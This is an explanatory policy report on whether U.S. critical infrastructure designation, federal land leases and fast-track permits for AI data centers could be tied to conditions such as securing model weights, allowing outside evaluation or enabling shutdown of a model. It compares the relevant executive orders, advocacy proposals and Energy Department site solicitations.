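# Critical infrastructure designation as a lever for AI safety conditions

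## What critical infrastructure designation does and which privileges data centers seek

Critical infrastructure designation is a government's official listing of a sector, asset or company as one whose failure would gravely harm the country. Familiar examples include power grids, water works, banks and telephone networks. Data centers, the buildings full of servers on which AI companies train and run their models, are among the newest candidates. Britain designated them in 2024, and some advocates in the United States want AI added to the federal list. Governments are also offering operators faster permits, public land and earlier grid connections to speed up construction.

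Some people think a government that grants data centers critical infrastructure status and privileges could ask for safety measures in return, such as protecting AI models against theft, giving outside evaluators access, or providing a way to shut down a dangerous system. How much it could ask for depends on the legal effect of designation, which in the United States is much more limited than one might expect from the name.

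### The American definition and the sixteen sectors

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, and the definition now sits at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on its security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that an asset is critical because of what would follow if the country lost it.

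The definition covers theft or sabotage at a data center well enough, but it is a poor fit for a model that does harm while running exactly as its owner intended, because no asset has been lost. The list includes dangerous things, such as nuclear reactors and chemical plants, but danger is not the statute's criterion for inclusion.

Meeting the definition does not by itself put anyone on a list. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept an inventory of individual assets since 2003, with mixed results. By 2006 it had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. The better-known designations cover whole sectors, and presidents make them by directive. The current list of sectors comes from the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22, in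 which President Biden named sixteen sectors and gave each a lead agency.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
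| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

Neither AI nor data centers have their own critical infrastructure sector. AI companies and cloud providers probably fall under the information technology sector, which the Congressional Research Service describes as including software developers and service providers. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a separate AI sector with its own lead agency.

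A lead agency is officially called a sector risk management agency. It is the everyday federal contact for companies in its sector. It assesses the sector's risks every two years, passes on intelligence about threats, helps during incidents and recommends protective measures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, coordinates all of these agencies. The role does not give an agency power to command companies. Biden wanted minimum security requirements in every sector, but the memorandum limits agencies to requirements "consistent with their authorities", meaning powers that Congress has granted in some other law. Where those powers fell short, agencies were to draft a request to Congress. The memorandum also calls for a list of "systemically important entities", companies whose failure would cascade across the country. The list is not public and is mainly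 used to decide whom the government helps first, though regulators are to consider it when they set requirements.

### Whether the memorandum still holds

In March 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14239, which ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy within 180 days and a shift of responsibility toward states and localities. CISA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had paused implementation of NSM-22 for the review. A February 2026 status note on the web page of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reports the pause and adds that DHS did not expect final guidance before June 2026, after which agencies would need more time to plan. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the order had called for within 90 days, came out in June 2026, about a year late.

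Official accounts from early 2026 describe NSM-22 as on hold rather than revoked. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still treated the sixteen sectors as current. In practice, the pause affects the memorandum's push for minimum requirements, the part that would have interested anyone seeking a lever for AI safety conditions.

In March 2025 DHS also abolished a forum that companies liked, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), along with an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Industry and government had met under CIPAC since 2006, and its legal exemption from open-meeting rules let companies talk frankly about their weaknesses. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, the oil and gas industry then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS could restore legal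 protection (FDD 2026). The oil and gas companies kept their critical infrastructure designation throughout, but they had relied on this separate protection to share information. A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in 2026, and CyberScoop, a trade news outlet, reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security has exempted it from the same open-meeting law.

### What the status brings, and what it leaves out

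Companies in a designated sector receive modest benefits. CISA offers them free vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring and visits from security advisers. Intelligence agencies share information about threats with them, and a 2002 law keeps confidential the weaknesses they report to DHS. Participation is voluntary, and companies largely identify themselves as members of the sector. None of these benefits moves a data center up the queue for electricity or exempts it from a zoning hearing.

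The designation itself also imposes few duties. Most come from separate regulations, and GAO (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, issued by 37 agencies across nine sectors. For years, CISA inspectors enforced binding security standards at chemical plants to keep terrorists from getting at the contents. Congress let the program lapse in July 2023, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the duty ended even though chemicals stayed on the sector list. Pipelines gained binding duties without any change in their status. The Transportation Security Administration had long had the power to regulate pipeline security but preferred voluntary standards. It issued binding directives after ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and disrupted East Coast gasoline supplies for most of a week.

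Belonging to a designated sector would trigger a duty in one partial exception, which required legislation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require certain companies in those sectors to report serious cyber incidents. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, a company would be covered if it operates in one of the sixteen sectors and exceeds a size threshold, with extra criteria for some sectors. In February 2026 DHS was still scheduling public meetings on how to make the proposed rule less burdensome.

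Privileges can be attached to critical status in the same way. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were critical, to help states decide whom to exempt from pandemic closures. The guidelines gave businesses no federal right to stay open, though some businesses claimed they did. But several states wrote the guidelines into their closure orders, which legally exempted the listed workers in those states only.

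### A 500-megawatt campus and its approvals

Following one project is the easiest way to see what a data center company wants. Suppose an operator, the company that builds and runs the site, plans an AI campus on several hundred acres of farmland at the edge of a small county. The tenant will be a developer, the company that trains the AI models. The campus will draw 500 megawatts (MW). At full load all year, it would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, or 2.5% of the 176 that the Department of Energy estimates all U.S. data centers used in 2023. That is most of what a reactor could supply. The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which is to restart under a contract with Google, has a capacity of 616 MW.

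A data center operator first needs land. It can buy farmland from willing owners without government approval, but to build on federal land it needs authorization from the agency that manages it, which can set terms much as a landlord would. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits encourages building on federal land.

The county then decides whether farmland may become an industrial site. *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that this decision is mostly local because even a data center that uses a lot of power has a compact footprint and seldom crosses jurisdictions the way a pipeline does. A refusal can end the project on that site, but it tends to come early, when the operator has spent little and can still try another county.

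A data center needs federal environmental review only if a federal agency has a decision to make about it. Leasing federal land would trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and so might a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland. A project on private land without wetlands may need no federal review, though some states have their own review laws. Where a review applies, the agency has to finish it before deciding, and opponents can then challenge it in court.

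The air permit is harder to avoid. The campus will have rows of diesel generators for power cuts and possibly gas turbines for everyday supply, and both pollute. A state agency usually issues the permit under authority delegated by the federal Clean Air Act. The operator of a large source of pollution needs the permit before construction begins, so a delay leaves contractors idle.

Interconnection, the process and agreement by which the campus joins the grid, comes last. The local utility, often together with a regional grid operator, studies whether its lines, substations and power plants can carry another 500 MW, then works out what it must build and who will pay. Delay tends to hurt most here, because a data center generally takes less time to build than a power plant or other electrical works, so an operator could have finished halls and expensive chips with no electricity to run them.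 PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, reported more than 60,000 MW of data center interest in its territory, over 13,000 of it in advanced planning. If all 13,000 arrived, PPL expected to be 6,000 MW short of generation within five or six years.

A data center operator could generate its own power instead of buying it from a utility. Some developers say this is faster because it avoids the regulatory steps that a utility's new plant would need. But the operator would need a more demanding air permit for gas turbines, and perhaps Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approval for a new interstate gas pipeline. If it chose a reactor, it would need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

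Critical infrastructure status does not decide any of these approvals. Those decisions fall to a county board, a state air regulator, a utility and occasionally a federal agency, and the Congressional Research Service finds no federal requirement or process common to all projects. Anyone hoping to attach AI safety terms to data center approvals therefore faces a practical obstacle before any legal one, because no single permit covers a data center. Operators most want faster access to power, which is largely up to utilities and grid operators. Their job is to supply electricity reliably, and they have no particular knowledge of AI.

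### Duties, and three ways to turn something off

A condition is a duty that a company must accept to get or keep a privilege. Unlike a rule that binds everyone in the field, it applies only to companies that take the privilege. The duties proposed for AI data centers, whether as conditions or as general rules, concern security, monitoring and shutdown.

A security obligation is a duty to protect a facility, its networks, its staff access or the models inside it against theft and sabotage. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. A monitoring obligation is a duty to report incidents, keep records, or admit inspectors or evaluators. On the example campus, some of this work would fall to the operator, who controls the fences, door badges and power supply, and some to the developer, who decides which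 of its employees can reach the weights, so a duty that binds only one of them would leave part of the work uncovered.

"Shutdown" needs more care, since people use the word for three quite different acts.

Curtailment means reducing or cutting off the electricity a facility draws, to protect the grid. On a hot evening, the grid operator might tell a data center campus to drop from 500 MW to 200 MW. Under a 2025 Texas law, data centers can be the first to be disconnected in a shortage. Curtailment applies regardless of what the computers are doing, and a campus with enough generators of its own may keep its models running throughout.

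Facility shutdown means closing all or part of a data center on official order, which stops whatever was running there. But the developer may be running the same model in other data centers, or have a stored copy of the weights that it can load elsewhere within hours. The order would therefore hurt the operator but might barely interrupt use of the model.

Model shutdown means stopping every running copy of a particular AI system. A shutdown order has to reach the developer and every company that hosts the model, some of which may be abroad. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it is hard to see to whom the order would be addressed. People worried about a dangerous AI system usually have this power in mind, and someone reading a headline could easily confuse it with one of the other two.

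A reader can test any claim that designation gives a government leverage over AI by asking what status the law confers and on whom, what privilege the holder gets, what duty the holder owes, and whether the law links these. The link exists if the status itself triggers the duty, as in the draft incident-reporting rule, or if the company loses its privilege for breaking the duty. The invented campus's tenant belongs, at most, to the information technology sector, and the campus's privileges would come from the county, the state and the utility. Neither the sector list nor any of the ordinary approvals obliges anyone to protect the model weights, let in an evaluator or stop a model on request.

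## The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States

In the summer of 2026, two advocacy groups proposed adding a seventeenth sector to the federal list. *Securing the Stack* (2026), published in June by the American Security Project, a national security think tank, calls for a sector for AI data centers. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed one covering the whole AI industry. Both groups want President Trump to act by memorandum, as Biden did, which would not require a vote in Congress.

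### What each group would cover

The American Security Project would limit its proposed sector to the largest sites. It borrows the threshold from President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, which applies to facilities that need more than 100 MW of new electric load for AI work. That would include the 500 MW campus but not a hospital's server room. Because the sector would consist of facilities, any duties would fall mainly on their operators. A developer that rents computing power might not belong to the sector, even though it controls the model weights inside the building.

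ARI's proposed sector would include any organization or facility whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It would cover models and their weights, data centers, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also cover power plants and fiber lines built specifically for AI computing, so the operator, the developer and the on-site gas turbines of the example campus would all be included. ARI asks CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to sort AI systems by capability, intended use and potential harm. Until they do, it will be unclear exactly which companies the sector includes.

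### CISA's four-part test

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 required DHS to review the list of critical infrastructure sectors and recommend additions. In response, CISA developed a four-part test for new sectors, which ARI applies to AI. The test guides the recommendation, but the president decides whether to add a sector.

A sector must be a collection of assets, systems or networks that serve common functions. AI data centers meet this definition fairly easily, since they all supply computing. ARI's version fits less well, because a chip factory and a chatbot service have quite different functions.

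A critical infrastructure sector must also be one whose loss would do debilitating harm to the country's security, economy or public health. ARI cites surveys of how many people use AI, including one from 2025 in which 51% of professional programmers used AI tools daily. Those surveys are weak evidence of debilitating harm, since a programmer who loses a coding assistant for a day can still write code. The American Security Project offers better evidence of dependence, counting more than 440 federal uses in which AI output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. ARI's best argument is that a handful of companies build the models on which everyone else's products run, so one corrupted model could cause trouble in many sectors at once. Adversaries already target data centers. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in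 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

The next part of the test is whether existing rules and institutions are inadequate. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers, and FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, protects only the systems that agencies use. AI probably passes this part most clearly, but the gap is mostly missing rules, which designation would not create.

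Finally, the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings, and that benefit depends on how much the government can offer. CISA lost about a third of its staff during the first year of Trump's second term, though *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances in September 2026. Congress also let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share threat information with the government, lapse in September 2025, and then extended it only to September 30, 2026. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure associations were still asking for a ten-year renewal in November.

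### Why space and the bioeconomy were refused

CISA had also proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology) as possible sectors, but Biden added neither in 2024. Senior officials said that space was already so embedded in many sectors that a separate sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

ARI argues that neither objection applies to AI. Its answer on the bioeconomy is fairly good. Stolen model weights, poisoned training data, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers) have no close equivalent elsewhere.

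ARI's answer on space is weaker. It says space was refused because it already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, but the officials' stated reason was that space cut across the other sectors, as AI does. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's proposal, relies on this when she argues for CISA as the lead agency. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, she says AI will be so prevalent across finance, energy and government that it needs an agency used to working with all of them.

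### What would become binding

Designation could bring one binding duty, reporting cyber incidents, but the rule that would require it is unfinished. Both groups want AI companies to report under a 2022 law, CIRCIA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found it still pending on November 10. Once the rule takes effect, a covered company would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

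Designation may add less here than the two groups suggest, because the 2024 draft would probably already cover a large AI developer as part of the information technology sector. Lawyers could also dispute whether the 2022 act covers a seventeenth sector, since the act defines its sectors by reference to a 2013 presidential directive that listed sixteen and that NSM-22 has since replaced.

The reporting duty is also narrow. A company would probably have to report the theft of model weights over a network, but might not have to report a physical intrusion into a server hall. The American Security Project complains that companies rarely disclose such intrusions. The rule would not cover a model that deceived its users unless the model also caused a cyber incident.

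The other duties that people discuss for AI would need more than a memorandum.

| Duty | Effect of designation alone | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting cyber incidents | Possible coverage under CIRCIA | A final rule that reaches the new sector |
| Minimum security standards | Voluntary guidance | A law that lets an agency set and enforce them |
| Inspections or outside evaluation | Visits by invitation | A law that grants a right of entry |
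| Background checks on staff | None | A law, or a contract with a government customer |
| Facility or model shutdown | None | A law that says who may order it and on what grounds |

NSM-22 confines the lead agencies to powers they already hold. ARI's recommendations reflect this limit. It asks Congress to direct CISA to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and to develop enforceable standards with the companies. The American Security Project is less careful, describing the lead agencies as having authority under NSM-22 to set minimum security requirements. It wants CISA and NIST to publish minimum standards for AI data centers but does not explain what would make a company follow them.

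The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, considers critical infrastructure policy unfit for any AI regulatory task because its boundaries are unclear, nearly anything can qualify, and the framework already struggles to meet its existing, nonregulatory goals. This is a good argument against using the sector list as a substitute for regulation, but a weaker one against ARI's request for a separate law, which Congress could write without changing the list.

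Neither group proposes a shutdown power. Their main worry is that an attacker or a power failure will take AI offline, and the American Security Project's goal is "continuity of compute". People who want to be able to stop a dangerous model would have to add that power to the proposals. Critical infrastructure sectors can include one. DHS is the lead agency for nuclear reactors, for example, while a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can order a reactor to shut down.

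### Faster permits with nothing attached

Both groups also want faster construction. ARI would let the lead agency coordinate financing, streamlined permitting and use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize defense orders. It cites the Institute for Progress's plan for Special Compute Zones, where the federal government would speed up construction of very large AI clusters. The American Security Project wants permitting reform for power supply, partly because spare data centers could take over when one fails.

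Neither group makes faster permits depend on better security. The American Security Project lists permitting reform and security baselines side by side, and an operator could ignore the baselines and still benefit from the reform.

The think tank's own estimates make this look like a missed opportunity. It estimates that by 2030 the country will need at least $500 billion of additional investment in computing and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. If that is roughly right, the defenses would cost 0.4% as much as the computing, and few operators would give up an earlier grid connection to avoid paying for them. However, the $2 billion figure comes from a commercial guide to data center costs, and protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service could cost far more. ARI cites a 2024 RAND study which found that the research needed for such defenses was still underdeveloped.

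The American Security Project also suggests a bill as an alternative to a presidential designation. H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act of 2025, would extend Defense Production Act authority to designated AI infrastructure projects. This kind of designation does bring a privilege, since the chosen projects could get government help obtaining what they need. But the bill is an odd substitute for a new sector, because helping particular projects would not by itself create a lead agency or a reporting duty.

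The American Security Project's short summary of H.R. 5927 mentions a different size threshold from the one the think tank prefers and no security condition. The omission is only weak evidence that the bill lacks such a condition, but it does suggest that the think tank was not backing the bill for its security terms.

### Who would be in charge

ARI's report leaves the choice of lead agency open. Maksimov proposed CISA because it already manages eight sectors and handles problems that cross between them. The American Security Project also wants CISA to lead. Two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expect difficulties.

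Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thinks that at least the most advanced models will one day count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector. But he predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump, and every agency has to agree on the lead before the paperwork can go through. Hayden remembers that the attempt to designate space stalled over the same question.

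Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually, along with data center operators. He doubts that copying the existing model would work, because the sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. He says a seventeenth sector could end up as active as the best of them or as inactive as the worst.

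The government may also be able to get much of the coordination without creating a new sector. ANCHOR-CI, which DHS launched on July 1, 2026 to replace the industry forum it had abolished, allows for councils that do not match the sixteen sectors. Smart Cities Dive describes sector, cross-sector and regional councils, as well as industry councils for businesses that span several sectors. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, the former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray names data center operators and cloud providers among the industries that have lacked a natural place, which an industry council would give them.

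Hayden says that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Smart Cities Dive and Murray describe a narrower power in the published framework, which gives CISA control over who sits on the councils. Joining a council does not oblige a company to secure its models, and the councils only advise. Companies may also be reluctant to take part because ANCHOR-CI lacks its predecessor's liability protections. It will expire after two years unless DHS renews it.

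CISA's standing in AI policy is uncertain. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave it the lead on a binding operational directive, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, but such directives bind only federal civilian agencies, not private companies. By November, CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA would have trouble winning Hayden's turf war from that position.

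In mid-2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, rejected calls to label AI itself critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports his view that AI is a capability derived from infrastructure, while the things it depends on, including data centers, are "probably critical". Andersen also wants CISA to concentrate on specific assets whose loss would do the most harm, and to rely less on broad sectors. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released on November 26, opens with modernizing federal systems.

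Andersen's position is closer to the American Security Project's than to ARI's. It could lead to a list of important data centers that includes the developers who train models there only as tenants. His successor may take a different position. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir, to lead CISA, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for November 19, according to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026).

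## Federal land and fast-track permits in the United States

Neither of the groups that want AI designated as a critical infrastructure sector would make faster permits depend on better security. President Biden tried to do so on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. His Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered companies federal land and faster permits for AI data centers and directed agencies to include security and model evaluation requirements in the leases. President Trump revoked it 190 days later, before the Energy Department had asked for any bids.

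### Biden's terms for federal land

The Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center", one able to produce a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its day. Bidders would have to describe the training work they planned and submit a plan for protecting the data center and its information, including rules on staff access. The departments would weigh security as one of sixteen criteria, alongside financing, labor standards and energy use, so a bidder with mediocre security could in principle have won on the other criteria.

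The lease was supposed to set the minimum requirements. Biden listed ten terms for it, four of which concerned the AI models or the people responsible for them.

| Lease term | What the company would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Security standards | Follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, selected by NIST, for everything at the site, including model weights |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum of understanding with NIST's AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations of the models at the site |
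| Investors | Report who was financing the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds |
| Government use | Help assess the models' national security implications regularly, and offer the government access on terms no worse than market rates |

The other six terms dealt with construction dates, clean energy, costs, American-made chips and spare computing for small firms.

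The security term was much firmer than the evaluation term. A company would have had to meet the security standards, whereas the evaluation memorandum was only meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The order set no test that a model had to pass and no consequence if evaluators found something alarming, and none of the ten terms let the government stop a model.

The evaluation term was broad, though, covering models that a company only ran or stored at the site as well as those it trained there. An operator that rented its halls to a developer would still have had to accept the term, and would presumably have needed the developer's agreement to give evaluators access to the models. Many data center rules leave this gap between operator and developer, which Biden's lease would have partly closed.

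### How a lease would have enforced them

Executive orders and presidential memoranda generally cannot impose new duties on private companies. A lease of federal land largely avoids this problem because the company agrees to the duties in exchange for the land. If the company broke them, the government could use whatever remedies the contract provided, most obviously ending the lease.

Biden left those remedies to the departments, but he also ordered the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same requirements as far as the law allowed.

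Companies that signed leases would also have received help with the approvals that delay ordinary projects. Agencies were to aim to issue every permit needed for construction by the end of 2025, assign staff to the environmental reviews, and carry out one general review of AI data centers that individual projects could build on. The Energy Department would work with grid operators to find spare connection capacity near the sites. Because this help was for projects on federal sites, a company could not get the faster permits without a lease.

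The arrangement had weaknesses even before Trump revoked it. The departments had to require the terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national security or the public interest, which left them room to drop a term. The security standards also lost part of their basis within a week. Biden wanted them to draw on guidelines developed under his 2023 AI order, but Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

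The departments also fell behind Biden's timetable, which called for them to seek bids by the end of March 2025 and name winners by the end of June. Instead, in April the Energy Department published a request for information about 16 possible sites, according to its *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. Nobody learned whether companies would have accepted the security terms.

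### The order that replaced it

Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revoked Biden's order. It helps "qualifying projects", which include data centers and the things they depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. A data center qualifies only if it needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work.

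A project then qualifies in any one of four ways:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A data center that meets the definition will almost automatically pass the load test, so the spending test matters mainly for suppliers.

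The Commerce Department is to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies are to create more categorical exclusions, which exempt certain kinds of project from a full environmental review. They are also to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. The federal permitting council can publish a schedule for a project and speed it along. The Army Corps of Engineers is to consider a nationwide wetlands permit for this kind of construction, and the Environmental Protection Agency is to revise rules that slow projects down.

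Most of this help is also available on private land. The 500 MW campus might get its wetlands permit sooner, but it would still need county approval and a grid connection.

The new order contains no duty to protect model weights, cooperate with evaluators, disclose investors or buy clean power. Its few references to security don't replace Biden's requirements. Agencies must offer financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", and leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base. Elsewhere in the order, national security is a reason for a project to receive help.

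Agencies would do better to attach security conditions to loans and leases than to the secretaries' power to designate projects. A secretary could refuse to designate a project if the company behind it would not secure its models, but any AI data center big enough to matter would already qualify by size and would not need the designation. Trump stopped requiring security terms in loans and leases but did not forbid agencies from adding them.

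### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

The Energy Department has the most experience with such leases so far. It announced its chosen sites the day after Trump signed his order. It then issued solicitations for the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky.

The Oak Ridge solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (Department of Energy, 2025), lists general requirements for a lease, some of them strict. Department staff may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. The tenant may not sublet without written approval, which the department can withhold "for any justifiable reason". The department may also end the lease under conditions that the lease will define.

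The department scrutinizes ownership most closely. Bidders must be American companies with majority domestic ownership and must disclose their foreign connections. A tenant has fifteen business days to report a change, and the department keeps reviewing the risk of foreign influence throughout the lease. It can require the removal of a person or company from the project, or terminate the lease if it cannot reduce the risk enough, and the tenant cannot appeal the department's decision on a review. These rules are a fairly close counterpart to Biden's term on investors.

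His terms on model weights and evaluation have no equivalent in these general requirements. The tenant's construction must satisfy the department's security rules, and the tenant may not harm the site's security, but these requirements mostly protect the government laboratory next door. The right of entry would let an inspector into the server hall, but it would not let an evaluator query a model or see who had copied its weights.

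The final contract could go further, since the solicitation includes a draft lease and a set of possible mandatory clauses, and allows for other requirements. However, the solicitation describes the deal as a real estate transaction outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs government purchasing, so the security clauses that bind many government suppliers would not apply automatically.

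Oak Ridge never got a data-center tenant. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy was not accepting the proposals it had solicited and had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

The Kentucky project is much further along. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the investment company Brookfield as developer and operator of a 1.8 gigawatt (GW) campus at Paducah. The energy company NextEra is to build the power supply, and the department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. The announcement covers jobs, electricity prices and surplus power for the grid, but does not mention securing or testing the models. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*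 lists technological readiness, financial viability and permitting plans as the criteria for judging Paducah bids, and the Savannah River criteria were the same.

In July 2026, the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River for a data center with 2 GW of on-site generation, as World Nuclear News reported in *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

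No signed lease at any of these sites is publicly known to include terms on model weights or evaluation. A lease could include such terms without a press release mentioning them, but the administration had just dropped the requirement and had little reason to add them quietly.

### Special Compute Zones

Before Trump replaced Biden's order, the Institute for Progress urged him to strengthen the order's security provisions. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, the think tank's Tim Fist proposed regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW, ten times the size of the example campus. The government would speed up construction and, in return, require companies to protect their technology against foreign states.

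A White House "czar" would choose the zones, favoring federal land, retiring coal plants and places with existing nuclear capacity. The government would then use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill the zones' orders for turbines and transformers first. It could use the same law to lend money for new kinds of power plant, on condition that companies invest in security and coordinate with the government on it. Fist cites 2009 smart-grid grants and the CHIPS and Science Act as precedents for attaching conditions to money. He would shorten environmental reviews through emergency procedures and national security exemptions.

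Fist justifies the exchange by arguing that companies in a race underinvest in security. A developer pays the full cost of protecting a powerful model from theft by a foreign government, but bears only part of the loss if the model is stolen, because the public would suffer too. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not. Faster construction would compensate the developer, making strong security "a sensible commercial decision". The government would also do some of the security work itself, by running mock attacks on data centers, screening staff and tracking equipment shipments.

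This argument from incentives explains well why companies might spend too little, but it does not measure the shortfall. The bargain also depends on the government withholding help from companies that refuse its terms, and Trump's order weakened that position by offering permits and finance without asking for better security. The government could still bargain with access to scarce equipment. Fist notes that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and a company facing that wait might accept quite demanding terms to get a turbine sooner.

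Fist argued that Biden's order had no adequate plan for permits or equipment shortages, insisted on clean energy when companies would need natural gas in the near term, and set security requirements too weak to stop a determined foreign state. Trump's order partly met the first complaint and fully met the second, but it removed the security requirements altogether.

Even the full proposal's conditions address only theft and sabotage. They would not require companies to submit their models to safety evaluations or to accept a shutdown power. The 5 GW minimum would also exclude the projects at Paducah and Savannah River.

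### Anthropic and AI Now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own plan, *Build AI in America* (2025), in the same month as Trump's order. The plan recommends leasing Defense and Energy Department land because projects there can avoid state and local zoning. A federal environmental review would replace the zoning process, and the federal government can speed up that review. As a last resort, Anthropic suggests using the Defense Production Act to require utilities to connect data centers that are vital to national security.

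Anthropic asks for several of the same privileges as Fist, but its plan does not offer security or testing commitments from developers in return. The plan's cybersecurity requirements cover imported energy equipment, which could contain backdoors. That concern is reasonable, but the burden would fall on equipment suppliers rather than on companies like Anthropic. The paper is about construction, so the omission does not prove that Anthropic opposes conditions. Still, Anthropic has an interest in safety and did not take an obvious opportunity to propose an exchange.

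The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, would prefer a ban. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes conditions in case Congress will not pass one. Federal data centers would be publicly owned and reserved for public research. They would run on renewable power at all hours, make up for lost local taxes and report monthly to a federal agency with enforcement powers. Communities could reject any project that used local water or regional power lines, which would restore much of the local control that Anthropic wants to avoid.

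AI Now is mainly concerned with pollution, electricity bills, private control of computing, and military or police uses. Its conditions would do little to prevent the theft of model weights or stop a model from behaving dangerously. They would also conflict with Biden's conditions, because his lease required companies to offer models for national security work, while AI Now would ban weapons research at the sites. People who agree that federal land should come with conditions may want very different ones, and trying to satisfy all of them would make private land look more attractive.

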